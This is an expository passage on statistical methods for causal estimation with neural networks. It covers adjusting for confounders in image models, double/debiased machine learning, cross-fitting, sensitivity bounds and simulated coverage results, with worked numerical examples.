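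Suppose again that $Y = 2X + 3Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are standard normal with correlation 0.5, so the mean of each variable given the other is half the other's value. The biased fit $3.5X$ then has a mean of $3.5 \times 0.5Z$ given $Z$, and subtracting this mean leaves $3.5(X - 0.5Z)$. The result is uncorrelated with $Z$, as intended, but it is 75% larger than the true residual effect, $2(X - 0.5Z)$. Subtraction removes only the part of the bias that $Z$ predicts, so the bias $1.5X$ becomes $1.5(X - 0.5Z)$.

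The correction has even less effect on a gradient explanation. The subtracted term depends only on $Z$, so the derivative with respect to $X$, with $Z$ held fixed, is 3.5 both before and after the correction.

The order of the steps matters. Regressing $Z$ out of $X$ first, and then regressing $Y$ on the remainder, $X - 0.5Z$, gives the correct slope of 2. Removing a confounder's influence is harder with images, where the confounder may affect many features nonlinearly. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) found that regressing a conventional set of confounders out of brain scan features controlled confounding less adequately than a test that conditions on those confounders flexibly.

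A successful check on the correlation can therefore be misleading. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) removed protected characteristics from the feature vectors of networks that read chest X-rays. Before the correction, a classifier could identify a patient's sex from one set of features with an AUC of 0.979; afterward, the AUC was 0.507. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means guessing. The classifier could no longer recover sex, but the weights on the remaining information could still be wrong.

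That may be enough for someone who only wants to hide sex from the predictions, although it is also hard to verify that a variable is hidden. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studied X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. After a linear method erased the tube from the features, the features passed two audits of the whole population, but these audits missed information about the tube that remained among patients with the same diagnosis.

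### Adversarial training

The network can also be trained from the start to avoid encoding the confounder. In a common design, a second network predicts the confounder from the first network's features, and training penalises the first network when those predictions are accurate. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) presents an end-to-end method for learning features invariant to confounders.

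Pfeuffer and colleagues analyse an idealised version, in which the network sees only $X$ and its mean prediction must be zero at every value of $Z$. They prove that the best such network is the closest permitted function to the biased fit. One can find it by alternating two steps, which we can follow in the example. Start with $3.5X$ and subtract its mean given $Z$, which leaves $3.5(X - 0.5Z)$. The network cannot see $Z$, so replace $Z$ by its mean given $X$. This gives

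$$3.5\,(X - 0.5 \times 0.5X) = 3.5 \times 0.75X = 2.625X$$

This function is again correlated with $Z$, so the steps repeat. Each round multiplies the slope by 0.75, so the slope converges to zero. The trained network would make the same prediction for everybody, even though the direct effect of $X$ is 2 per unit.

| Function | Formula | Value at $X = 1$, $Z = 1$ | Correlated with $Z$? |
|---|---|---|---|
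| True direct effect | $2X$ | 2 | Yes |
| True residual effect | $2(X - 0.5Z)$ | 1 | No |
| Network trained on $X$ alone | $3.5X$ | 3.5 | Yes |
| The same network after regressing out $Z$ | $3.5(X - 0.5Z)$ | 1.75 | No |
| Network trained on $X$ under the constraint | $0$ | 0 | No |

The true direct effect is correlated with $Z$, so a method that rules out this correlation can't recover it. The true residual effect satisfies the constraint but depends on $Z$, which the adversarial network doesn't take as input. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the constrained network recovers neither effect whenever part of the effect of $X$ is mediated.

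Real images are usually less extreme because they contain features unrelated to $Z$ that the network can still use. Practitioners also tend to use a penalty instead of a strict constraint. The size of the penalty sets the trade-off between accuracy and decorrelation, and no size corresponds to a clear estimand. In 2018, Park and colleagues hypothesised that removing confounders before comparing groups discards information that distinguishes adolescents who drink from those who don't.

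### Why adding the confounder can fail

A linear regression adjusts for a measured confounder by including it as a variable. The obvious equivalent for a neural network is to jointly train a network for $f_X$ and a second function for $f_Z$, and add their outputs. Neural additive models do this with a small network for each input.

The difficulty is concurvity, the nonlinear version of the copied columns in the previous section. Suppose there are functions $g_X$ and $g_Z$, not both zero, such that $g_X(X) = g_Z(Z)$ for every case in the data. Then for any number $\lambda$, the pair

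$$f_X - \lambda g_X \quad \text{and} \quad f_Z + \lambda g_Z$$

gives exactly the same predictions as $f_X$ and $f_Z$. The training loss can converge to its minimum while the division between image and covariate remains arbitrary.

This happens at any sample size if the covariate can be determined exactly from the image. With a flexible network, it can also happen by interpolation. For example, a last layer with 2,048 features can usually reproduce any list of 2,000 numbers, including the ages of 2,000 patients, even if their scans contain no information about age.

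*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken et al., 2023) demonstrates concurvity with two inputs, a standard normal $X_1$ and its absolute value $X_2 = |X_1|$, and an outcome equal to $X_2$. The inputs are uncorrelated, but the network for $X_1$ can learn the absolute value function, and the two fitted functions had a correlation of 0.92. Penalizing the correlation between the functions reduced it to $-0.03$ with little loss of accuracy.

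The penalty makes a model easier to read but doesn't identify the true division. When Siems and colleagues gave the model two identical inputs, the penalised version used only one of them, and which one depended on its random starting weights. In the worked example, the true parts $2X$ and $3Z$ have a correlation of 0.5, but the best linear fit with uncorrelated parts is $4Z$, which gives $X$ no effect.

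Semi-structured networks, which combine a network with an ordinary regression, avoid the ambiguity by making the network's features uncorrelated with the covariates. Subtracting the mean given $Z$ cancels the arbitrary part $\lambda g_X$, which is a function of $Z$, but it also removes the mediated part. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that this method identifies the residual effect rather than the direct effect. The residual effect is a valid target if the analyst wants to estimate it.

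### Refitting the last layer

To estimate the direct effect, Pfeuffer and colleagues restrict the problem to the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features $\phi(X)$, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Once the features are fixed, adding a covariate is almost the same as adding one to an ordinary regression. The procedure with two folds is as follows.

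1. Divide the data into two halves. Train a network on the first half to predict $Y$ from $X$ alone, then keep its features and discard its last layer.
2. Compute these features for every case in the second half. Regress each feature and the outcome on $Z$, using splines or another flexible regression if the relationship may be curved, and keep the residuals.
3. Regress the outcome residuals on the feature residuals with a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Choose $\lambda$ on validation data.
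4. Subtract the resulting image effect from the outcome and regress the remainder on $Z$ to estimate $f_Z$.
5. Exchange the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two sets of estimated effects.

If $\Phi$ is the centred table of features, $y$ the centred outcomes and $M_Z$ the matrix that takes residuals after regression on $Z$, the weights from the third step are

$$\hat\beta_X = (\Phi^\top M_Z \Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \Phi^\top M_Z\, y$$

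To check this on the example, suppose the first step produces a single feature, the biased fit $3.5X$. After regression on $Z$, the feature becomes $3.5(X - 0.5Z)$ and the outcome becomes $2(X - 0.5Z)$. With a negligible ridge penalty, the new weight is $2/3.5$, and multiplying it by the original feature gives $2X$. The remainder is $3Z$. The refit removes the bias from training without the confounder because it estimates a new weight and needs only a useful feature from the first step.

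Separate halves are necessary because features trained on a case have already adapted to the noise in its outcome. Exchanging the halves is a form of cross-fitting, and the next section covers its theory. The regression includes a ridge penalty because the number of features can approach or exceed the number of cases. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that, given the trained features and a suitable regression on $Z$, the estimated weights converge to a well-defined limit as long as $\lambda$ grows more slowly than the sample size. This proof establishes consistency but doesn't provide a standard error for the image effect.

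The learned features can also lack information needed for the refit. Suppose the outcome were $2X - 4Z$, with the same correlation of 0.5. The bias would be $-2X$, exactly canceling the direct effect. Training on $X$ alone would not push a network to represent $X$ in its last layer, and if $X$ were missing there, reweighting the features could not recover it. In general, the refit estimates the best approximation to $f_X$ that the learned features allow.

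To predict for a new scan without using the person's own age or sex, the analyst averages the model's predictions over the distribution of $Z$. A gradient or other attribution computed on the refitted $f_X$ describes the image effect after controlling for $Z$. *Confounder-Aware Visualization of ConvNets* (2019) tried to obtain confounder-free saliency maps from an already trained network by backpropagating only through internal features unrelated to the confounder. This method filters the features but keeps their weights from the original training.

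### Tests on simulated images and brain scans

Pfeuffer and colleagues first tested the method on simulated images of 20 by 60 pixels, where they knew the true effects. Each image had three areas of varying brightness. One tracked the confounder without affecting the outcome, one tracked the confounder and affected the outcome, and one affected the outcome independently of the confounder. The confounder also affected the outcome directly. They drew 50 datasets for each setting, with training sizes from 400 to 25,600 in the main runs. They then compared the estimated image effect with the true one on 800 test images.

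With the controls in the last layer, bias and variance shrank as the sample grew, however strong the confounder was. Without controls, the bias persisted at every sample size and grew with the confounder's strength. The same was true of post-hoc orthogonalisation, judged against the residual effect it is meant to recover. Joint training of the image network and covariate effect eventually approached the direct effect but needed more data than refitting. The refitting results hardly changed when the network size varied from about 9,000 to 531,000 parameters, while joint training had a larger error at all sample sizes.

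The method failed to recover the direct effect when the image encoded the confounder perfectly, as concurvity implies, but it still recovered the residual effect. Noisy measurement of the confounder also left a bias that didn't shrink with more data. When the measurement was pure noise, the bias equalled that of the uncontrolled network. Because the simulation was additive by construction, these results test the estimation procedure but not the additivity assumption.

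The second test was to predict high alcohol consumption from UK Biobank brain scans, with 14,617 people for training and 4,505 for testing. To create a known confounder, Pfeuffer and colleagues resampled the people so that consumption depended strongly on sex and, in one version, equally strongly on age. They treated sex as the signal to find and age as the confounder. They removed the association between age and consumption from the test data, so a network that had relied on age would do worse.

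The image network was a three-dimensional ResNet-50 with 2,048 features in its last layer, trained on 5,000 resampled cases. The uncontrolled network's test AUC fell from about 0.70 to about 0.62 when age confounding was present in the training data. Refitting with age as a control recovered most of the lost AUC, but only when the features and the last layer were fitted on separate data. Cross-fitting gave more stable results with three folds than with two.

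The experiment supports the claim that the method can remove a known shortcut from a large network. It is weaker evidence about alcohol and the brain, because the predictive signal came mostly from sex differences that the resampling had introduced. Controlling for sex as well removed most of the predictive power, as expected. The true image effect is unknown in real scans, so AUC can only test it indirectly. The estimated coefficients of age and sex were close to the values used in the resampling but not equal to them, possibly because the real consumption data already contained some age and sex differences.

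### When controls do harm

The additive equation assumes that the image effect is the same at every value of the covariates. If a difference in brain structure raised the risk of misuse in men but not in women, there would be no single $f_X$, and the additive model would return some mixture of the two effects. Pfeuffer and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

Some variables also don't belong in the model, even if the analyst has measured them perfectly. One kind is a mediator, which lies on the causal path from the input to the outcome. If a brain difference makes people more impulsive and impulsiveness leads them to drink, controlling for impulsiveness removes the part of the brain's effect on drinking that runs through impulsiveness. This reverses the age example, in which the covariate acted through the brain.

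A collider is a common effect of two variables, and controlling for it can create an association between them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of a hospital that admits everyone with at least one of two diseases and nobody else. The diseases are independent, and each affects 10% of the population. Among the hospital's patients, everyone without the first disease must have the second, but only 10% of those with the first disease have the second. The diseases therefore have a strong negative association among patients, even though neither affects the other. Controlling for a collider can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In a numerical example from *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, it changes the coefficient from the correct value of 0.20 to $-0.19$.

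Held-out accuracy cannot identify these mistakes, because including a collider may improve a predictive model even though it biases a causal estimate (*Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data*, 2018). *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that even controlling for a variable measured before the treatment can introduce bias, for instance when the variable is a common effect of two hidden causes. Choosing controls therefore requires an argument about what causes each variable.

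### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

None of these methods can control for a confounder that nobody measured. One can still ask how much bias a hidden confounder of a given strength could cause, and Chernozhukov and colleagues answer this for estimates from machine learning. Many causal quantities, including the average treatment effect, are weighted averages of the outcome. For a binary treatment, the weights come from the inverse of each person's probability of receiving the treatment they got. Leaving out a confounder causes errors in both the outcome regression and the weights, and the bias is the covariance of the two errors. Its size is

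$$|\text{bias}| = |\rho| \times \sqrt{R_Y^2 \cdot \frac{R_D^2}{1 - R_D^2}} \times S$$

In the simplest case, where the treatment enters the outcome equation linearly, the hidden confounder explains a share $R_Y^2$ of the remaining outcome variance and a share $R_D^2$ of the remaining treatment variance. The correlation between the two errors is $\rho$. The data determine only $S$, the ratio of the remaining standard deviation of the outcome to that of the treatment. The analyst has to argue for upper limits on the other terms, and setting $|\rho|$ to 1 covers the worst case.

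In the worked example, suppose that $Z$ is hidden and that the outcome has additional noise with a standard deviation of 4.5. Then $Z$ explains a quarter of the remaining variance of both $Y$ and $X$, and $S$ is about 5.2. The formula gives

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times \frac{0.25}{0.75}} \times 5.2 = 1.5$$

which is exactly the bias. An analyst who sees a slope of 3.5 and assumes that no hidden confounder explains more than a quarter of either variance would report a range from 2 to 5, before allowing for sampling error. The true slope is at the lower end.

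Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the bound to 401(k) plans, tax-deferred retirement accounts that some US employers offer. In survey data from 1991, people eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than others. When the researchers used random forests to adjust for income, age and other covariates, the estimated effect was $9,002, with a standard error of $1,394. Neural networks could replace the random forests in this method.

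Employer generosity is a possible hidden confounder, since some employers might match employees' contributions. Chernozhukov and colleagues assumed that firm characteristics explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets and 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. Under that assumption, the bias could be as large as $4,196. The lower confidence limit for the effect, allowing for both this bias and sampling error, was $2,497, still above zero.

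Chernozhukov and colleagues also report a robustness value of 5.4%, meaning that a confounder explaining less than 5.4% of the remaining variation in both eligibility and assets could not bring the lower confidence limit to zero. Readers can judge whether a stronger confounder is plausible by comparing it with measured variables. A hidden variable as strong as income could overturn the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. They consider it implausible that firm characteristics matter more than income in job choice, and a reader who disagrees would have to distrust the estimate.

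The percentages do not transfer automatically to other estimands. For the average effect of a binary treatment in a fully flexible model, the treatment-side measure becomes the relative gain in average precision (the inverse of the variance) from knowing the hidden variable. For the average effect among treated people, it is the gain in their average odds of treatment. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) gives the same warning when extending the method to comparisons over time. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) extends the method to selected samples, where a hidden variable may affect both the outcome and who is observed.

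These bounds apply to a single number averaged over a population, such as a treatment effect or an average slope. A researcher could define the volume of one brain region as the treatment and use the bounds for its average effect. They do not bound the error in $f_X$ for one person's scan, where a hidden confounder may cause much more bias than it does on average.

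## Estimating a causal effect with networks as helpers

The last-layer refit in the previous section used a network to describe the variable of interest, an image, and its theory gave no standard error for the image effect. Valid standard errors are easier to get when the variable of interest is an ordinary number, such as a dose or a yes-or-no treatment, and networks handle only the control variables. The estimand is then one number that the analyst chose in advance. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general method, called double or debiased machine learning.

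### The plug-in estimate and its bias

The simplest case is the partially linear model,

$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + U, \qquad D = m(X) + V$$

where $D$ is the treatment and $X$ is a list of controls. The error $U$ averages zero at every value of $X$ and $D$, and $V$ averages zero at every value of $X$. If $X$ includes all the confounders, $\theta$ is the causal effect of one more unit of $D$. The functions $g$ and $m$ are nuisance functions, which we have to estimate on the way to $\theta$ but don't care about for their own sake. A network suits this job because only its predictions enter the calculation.

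A plug-in estimate puts a fitted model in place of the true function, with no correction. Here, that means training a network $\hat g$, subtracting its predictions from $Y$ and regressing the remainder on $D$. With $e_g = \hat g - g$ for the network's error, and $\hat g$ trained on separate data, the estimate misses $\theta$ in large samples by

$$-\frac{E[m(X)\,e_g(X)]}{E[D^2]}$$

If the network underestimates $g$ for people who usually get a high dose, the regression attributes the shortfall to the dose. Flexible models make such systematic errors because they need regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, to avoid fitting noise. These errors typically shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, so with enough data the bias becomes large relative to the standard error.

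### Regressing residuals on residuals

We can eliminate $g$ by averaging the outcome equation at each value of $X$. This gives $\ell(X) = E[Y \mid X] = \theta m(X) + g(X)$, and subtracting it from $Y$ leaves

$$Y - \ell(X) = \theta\,\bigl(D - m(X)\bigr) + U$$

So we train one network $\hat\ell$ to predict the outcome from the controls and another, $\hat m$, to predict the treatment from the controls. Then we regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The estimate is the value of $\theta$ at which the following score averages zero over the data:

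$$\psi = (D - \hat m(X))\,\bigl[\,Y - \hat\ell(X) - \theta\,(D - \hat m(X))\,\bigr]$$

To see what the networks' errors do, write $e_m$ and $e_\ell$ for them and suppose that the networks were trained on separate data. At the true $\theta$, the terms containing only one error average zero, and the mean of the score is

$$E[e_m e_\ell] - \theta\,E[e_m^2]$$

Halving the errors in both nuisance functions divides the resulting bias by four, so its derivative with respect to the size of the errors is zero when the errors are zero. A score with this property is called orthogonal, meaning that its mean does not change, to first order, when the nuisance functions are slightly wrong. With the plug-in estimate, halving the error only halves the bias.

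Suppose an analyst has 10,000 observations, and $U$, $V$, $m(X)$ and $g(X)$ each have mean zero and variance 1. Suppose also that the treatment has no effect, so $\theta = 0$ and $\ell = g$, and that each network has a root mean squared error of 0.05. The analyst could use the two-network method or either network alone.

| What the analyst subtracts | Largest possible bias | Standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval at that bias |
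|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome only | 0.025 | 0.007 | 6% |
| Predicted treatment only | 0.05 | 0.014 | 6% |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 94% |

An analyst using only one network could find a highly significant effect that doesn't exist, but with both networks the largest bias is a quarter of a standard error.

The bias is negligible in large samples if the products of errors shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This holds if each network's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 at this sample size. Errors of 0.1 could cause a bias of 0.01, a full standard error, and reduce coverage to 83%. A very accurate treatment network can compensate for a poor outcome network, but the reverse is true only if $\theta$ is zero, because of the term $\theta E[e_m^2]$.

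### Cross-fitting

The calculation assumed that the networks were not trained on the cases used in the regression. Suppose instead that the outcome network has partly fitted the noise in its training outcomes, so its prediction for a training case is $\ell(X)$ plus 5% of that case's deviation from $\ell(X)$. If the regression uses the training data, every outcome residual is 5% too small, and so is the estimate. If the true effect is 1, the estimate centres on 0.95, five standard errors too low. Chernozhukov and colleagues use a similar example to show that the bias from overfitting can grow relative to the standard error even when the network's error shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

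Cross-fitting avoids this without sacrificing half of the data. The analyst divides the data into folds, trains both networks on all folds but one, and computes residuals on the remaining fold. Repeating this for every fold gives each case a residual from networks that were not trained on it. The analyst then pools the residuals and runs one regression. In the experience of Chernozhukov and colleagues, four or five folds work better than two, probably because the networks then have more training data.

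### The influence function and the standard error

The influence function gives the amount by which each observation moves an estimate to first order. For the residual regression, it is $V_i U_i / E[V^2]$, so that

$$\hat\theta \approx \theta + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{V_i U_i}{E[V^2]}$$

In the example, a case with $V = 2$ and $U = 1.5$ raises the estimate by $3/10{,}000$. The standard error is the standard deviation of the influence function divided by $\sqrt n$. In practice, the analyst uses the residuals in place of $U$ and $V$.

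This formula has no term for the networks' random seeds or architecture. According to the theory, their effect is too small to matter, and an analyst can check this by retraining the networks. If the estimate changes by a large fraction of its standard error, the interval is too narrow to support a claim that should hold regardless of which network was trained.

Influence functions also provide a way to construct orthogonal scores. The plug-in estimate solves an equation with the score $D(Y - \theta D - g(X))$. The adjustment for estimating $g$ is $-m(X)(Y - \theta D - g(X))$, and adding it gives the orthogonal score $(D - m(X))(Y - \theta D - g(X))$. *Debiased Machine Learning for Count Data* (2026) applies debiasing to a partially linear Poisson model and uses a network for the outcome's nuisance function.

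### When the effect differs between people

The partially linear model assumes the same $\theta$ for everybody. In the earlier example of two groups of children, with effects of 1 and 5 points, it would return 2.06 instead of the average effect of 3, however good the networks were. For a binary treatment $T$, the doubly robust score avoids this. Let $\mu_1(X)$ and $\mu_0(X)$ be the mean outcomes with and without treatment at a given $X$, and let $p(X)$ be the probability of treatment. Each person's score is

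$$\hat\mu_1(X) - \hat\mu_0(X) + \frac{T\,(Y - \hat\mu_1(X))}{\hat p(X)} - \frac{(1-T)\,(Y - \hat\mu_0(X))}{1 - \hat p(X)}$$

and the average over everybody estimates the average treatment effect. The first two terms are the outcome networks' prediction of the effect. The third corrects $\hat\mu_1$ using its errors on treated people, and the weight $1/\hat p(X)$ lets each of them stand in for similar people who went untreated. The last term does the same for $\hat\mu_0$.

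Suppose that people of a certain type would score 10 with treatment, that the network predicts 8, and that a quarter of them get the treatment. The treated quarter have residuals that average 2, the weight is 4, and the correction averages $0.25 \times 4 \times 2 = 2$, which restores the prediction to 10. If the estimated probability were 0.5 instead, the weight would be 2 and the corrected prediction would be 9. If the outcome network had been right, the residuals would have averaged zero and the wrong weight would have done no harm. In general, the remaining error is

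$$(\hat\mu_1 - \mu_1)\left(1 - \frac{p}{\hat p}\right)$$

which is again a product of two errors.

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) tests doubly robust scores and cross-fitting in a simulation with 10,000 repetitions. The doubly robust score had 94.5% coverage with cross-fitting and 91.1% without it. Scores that used only the outcome regression or only the weights had between 81.5% and 85.3% coverage, and cross-fitting hardly helped them. Their coverage was this low even though their intervals used the estimator's true standard deviation, which an analyst would not know.

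### Are deep networks accurate enough?

The theory so far applies to any learner whose errors are small enough. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, proved that deep ReLU networks can qualify. They assume a bounded outcome and a target function with $\beta$ bounded derivatives in $d$ continuous covariates. The network is fully connected, its depth grows as $\log n$, its width grows as a power of $n$ that depends on $\beta$ and $d$, and its weights have no size limit. With high probability, its mean squared error is then at most

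$$C\, n^{-\beta/(\beta+d)} \log^8 n$$

apart from a smaller term. For the squared error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, $\beta$ must exceed $d$, so the outcome function and the treatment probability must both have more bounded derivatives than there are covariates. Under this condition, and with overlap and no unmeasured confounding, the doubly robust estimate is approximately normal and the usual interval is valid in large samples. The proof doesn't need cross-fitting, because Farrell and colleagues bound the overfitting term directly.

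The smoothness requirement came partly from the proof, which used a wider network than necessary. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) constructs a narrower network and obtains the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible for functions of this smoothness. With this rate, $\beta$ only has to exceed $d/2$. Ten covariates then require at least six bounded derivatives instead of eleven, but 150 covariates still require 76. Tang also shows that networks can do better when the function is a composition of simpler functions with few inputs each, or when the covariates lie on a low-dimensional surface. Either condition may be plausible in an application, but the theorem doesn't establish that it holds.

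The bound is also of little use for any particular dataset. At 10,000 observations, $\log^8 n$ is about 52 million, so the theorem shows how the error shrinks as $n$ grows but doesn't usefully limit its size unless the unknown constant $C$ is tiny.

### Catalogs in the mail

Farrell and colleagues applied the method to 292,657 customers of a US retailer, which had mailed a catalog to a randomly chosen two-thirds of them. The outcome was each customer's spending over three months, which averaged $7.31. The data included about 150 covariates. They trained eight network architectures with one to three hidden layers and 4,622 to 17,992 parameters.

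The estimated average effect of a catalog ranged from $2.37 to $2.61, depending on the network architecture. The 95% interval was $2.02 to $2.72 for the lowest estimate and $2.27 to $2.93 for the highest. In a placebo test, a random half of the customers who had received no catalog were labelled as having received one, and the estimated effects centred on zero, as they should.

They also estimated the profit per customer under three mailing policies. With the first architecture, the estimate was 2.02 if nobody got a catalog, 2.23 if everybody did, and 2.37 if only customers who had bought something in the previous calendar year did. All eight architectures gave the same ranking. The separate intervals for the last two policies overlap slightly, so a firm choosing between them should use the same score to estimate the difference in profit directly.

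This is an easy test for the method because the retailer randomised the mailing, so everyone had the same probability of treatment and the networks had no confounding to remove. Even so, the highest and lowest estimates from the same data differ by about 1.4 standard errors, and none of the eight intervals accounts for this variation.

### Networks that estimate a model's parameters

A firm may want to know how the effect differs between customers, and not only the average. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, start with an economic model and let a network turn its parameters into functions of personal characteristics. Their example is a field experiment in which a South African lender randomised the interest rates in its loan offers. The probability that a person with characteristics $x$ applies at interest rate $r$ is

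$$G\bigl(\theta_1(x) + \theta_2(x)\,r\bigr)$$

where $G$ is the logistic curve. The hidden layers take in $x$ and produce the two numbers $\theta_1(x)$ and $\theta_2(x)$. A final layer with no free weights combines them with $r$, and training minimises the loss of the whole model. The network therefore learns how people differ, while the economic model fixes how the interest rate enters.

To show why the fixed part matters, they first ignored personal characteristics and fitted demand to the interest rate alone, using 40,507 people and 46 different rates. A random forest predicted constant demand above the highest observed rate, which made the most profitable interest rate infinite. An unrestricted network nearly matched the logistic model within the range of the data but predicted very different demand outside it. The logistic model led to a reasonable price, though its extrapolation is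 still an assumption that an economist can state and defend.

Inference again uses an influence function. Farrell and colleagues show that ordinary derivatives of the model are enough to calculate it, as they would be if the parameters were plain numbers. The software that trains the network can compute these derivatives automatically, so researchers don't need a new derivation for every model. The resulting intervals apply to averages, such as the mean of $\theta_2(x)$ or the expected profit from personalised prices, but not to $\theta_2(x)$ for one person.

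### Automatic debiasing

Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh automate the correction in a different way in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning of Causal and Structural Effects* (2018). Many estimands have the form $E[h(W, f_0)]$, where $W$ is one observation, $f_0$ is the regression function and $h$ is linear in $f_0$. For the average treatment effect, $h$ is $f_0(1,X) - f_0(0,X)$, and for an average slope it is a partial derivative. For such an estimand, there is often a function $\alpha$, the Riesz representer, with

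$$E[h(W, f)] = E[\alpha(X)\, f(X)]$$

for every candidate function $f$, where $X$ now includes the treatment. The debiased estimate is the average of

$$h(W, \hat f) + \hat\alpha(X)\,\bigl(Y - \hat f(X)\bigr)$$

The first part is the plug-in estimate, and the second uses the regression's errors to correct it.

For an average slope with one standard normal input, $\alpha(x) = x$. Suppose the true function is $f_0(x) = 2x$ and regularisation has shrunk the network to $1.8x$. The average gradient is 1.8, the average of $X(Y - 1.8X)$ is 0.2, and the sum is 2. With this correction, the average gradient estimates a population target, the average slope of $f_0$. A similar correction works for some importance measures based on Shapley values.

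In the treatment example, $\alpha$ equals $1/p(X)$ for treated people and $-1/(1-p(X))$ for the others, which gives the doubly robust score. For other estimands, the formula may be unknown or awkward, but $\alpha$ can still be learned by minimising the average of $\alpha(X)^2 - 2h(W,\alpha)$. By the definition above, this average equals the mean squared distance to the true representer minus a constant, so minimising it requires only $h$ and the data. *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) describes a network that learns $f$ and $\alpha$ together from a shared representation of the covariates. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* points out that learning $\alpha$ directly can also be more stable than dividing by small estimated probabilities.

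### What the interval takes for granted

Debiasing removes only errors in estimating the nuisance functions. If a confounder is missing from $X$, the interval centres on the wrong number, and the analyst needs the sensitivity bounds from the previous section.

Overlap is often poor when there are many covariates, because a good network may predict the treatment almost perfectly. Suppose in the earlier example that $D$ has variance 1 and that $X$ explains 99% of it. With the same network errors of 0.05, the standard error rises from 0.01 to about 0.09. The largest bias rises from 0.0025 to 0.2, because the product of the errors is now divided by a very small residual variance. Coverage could fall below 50%. Debiasing with a learned representer has the same limitation. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning via Riesz Regression* (2021) notes that a representer exists only if the estimand is a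 continuous functional of the regression, which for a mean regression is equivalent to a finite bound on the estimator's variance.

Farrell and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the network exactly minimises the training loss. Real training takes small random steps and may stop before reaching that minimum. Seven of the eight networks in the catalog study also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so changes the loss being minimised. *Semiparametric M-estimation with overparameterized neural networks* (2025) develops theory for networks with very many parameters. With cross-fitting, the predictions can come from any training method, as long as their errors are small.

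Held-out data can't easily confirm that they are. In the example, a network with an error of 0.05 has an expected squared loss of 1.0025, and a perfect one has a loss of 1. The loss on 10,000 held-out cases has a standard error of about 0.014 with normal noise, and the analyst doesn't know that the best possible loss is 1. Comparing two networks on the same cases is more precise, but it only shows which one is better.

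### Coverage in finite samples

Xu, Ma and Xiang (2026), in *Analytical and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Double Machine Learning*, tested the residual regression on simulated data where they knew $\theta$. They used five folds, repeated the split ten times and took the median estimate. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 3 to 16 units, and they tuned them for each setting. Most settings had 500 simulated datasets. The confidence intervals had a nominal coverage of 95%.

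| Setting | True $\theta$ | Network bias, n = 3,000 | Network coverage, n = 1,000 | Network coverage, n = 3,000 | Linear regression coverage, n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.6 | −0.006 | 89.0% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Nonlinear, continuous treatment | 0.6 | −0.018 | 96.0% | 88.6% | 0% |
| The same with a larger effect | 5 | −0.258 | 18.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Nonlinear, binary treatment | 0.6 | −0.034 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 71.4% |
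| The same with a larger effect | 5 | −0.209 | 43.6% | 27.6% | 75.6% |
| 60 covariates, 50 of them noise | 5 | −2.127 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In several settings, more data made coverage worse because the standard error shrank faster than the bias. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeating the whole estimation on resampled data, did not reliably fix this. With the larger effect and 3,000 observations, they covered $\theta$ in 91.4% of datasets when the treatment was continuous and in none when it was binary.

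The second and third settings differ only in $\theta$, and the term $-\theta E[e_m^2]$ in the mean of the score suggests why the estimates were so much worse with the larger effect. Errors in the treatment network act like measurement error in the treatment, which pulls the estimate towards zero in proportion to $\theta$. The outcome network also has a harder function to learn, since $\ell$ contains $\theta m(X)$. Linear regression had the same bias, 0.213, in both settings because, when both learners are linear, the outcome error includes exactly $\theta$ times the treatment error, and the terms that depend on $\theta$ cancel.

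These results don't show that large, well-tuned networks would fail in the same way, and Xu and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which networks were robust. The underlying problem also occurs with other methods. *Perturbed Double Machine Learning* (2025) shows undercoverage with the lasso, a penalised linear regression, when the true nuisance functions have too many relevant variables.

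The true $\theta$ is unknown in real data, but estimates from different learners can still be compared. Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of rurality on obesity in 2,999 US counties. For each step on a nine-point scale of rurality, linear regression gave an increase of 0.06 percentage points in the obesity rate, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11. A random forest gave 0.09, and the network gave 0.36, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.42. The network's interval doesn't overlap with either of the others, a disagreement that an analyst who tried only one learner would have missed.

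### An interval for the effect, not for the network

Even when every assumption is true, the interval measures uncertainty only about $\theta$, not about the networks' attribution scores. Two outcome networks that predict equally well will give almost the same estimated effect, even if their attribution scores differ as widely as those of the models with copied inputs. Orthogonality makes the interval valid by making the estimate insensitive to small changes in the networks. This insensitivity also means that the estimate contains almost no information about how the networks compute their predictions.

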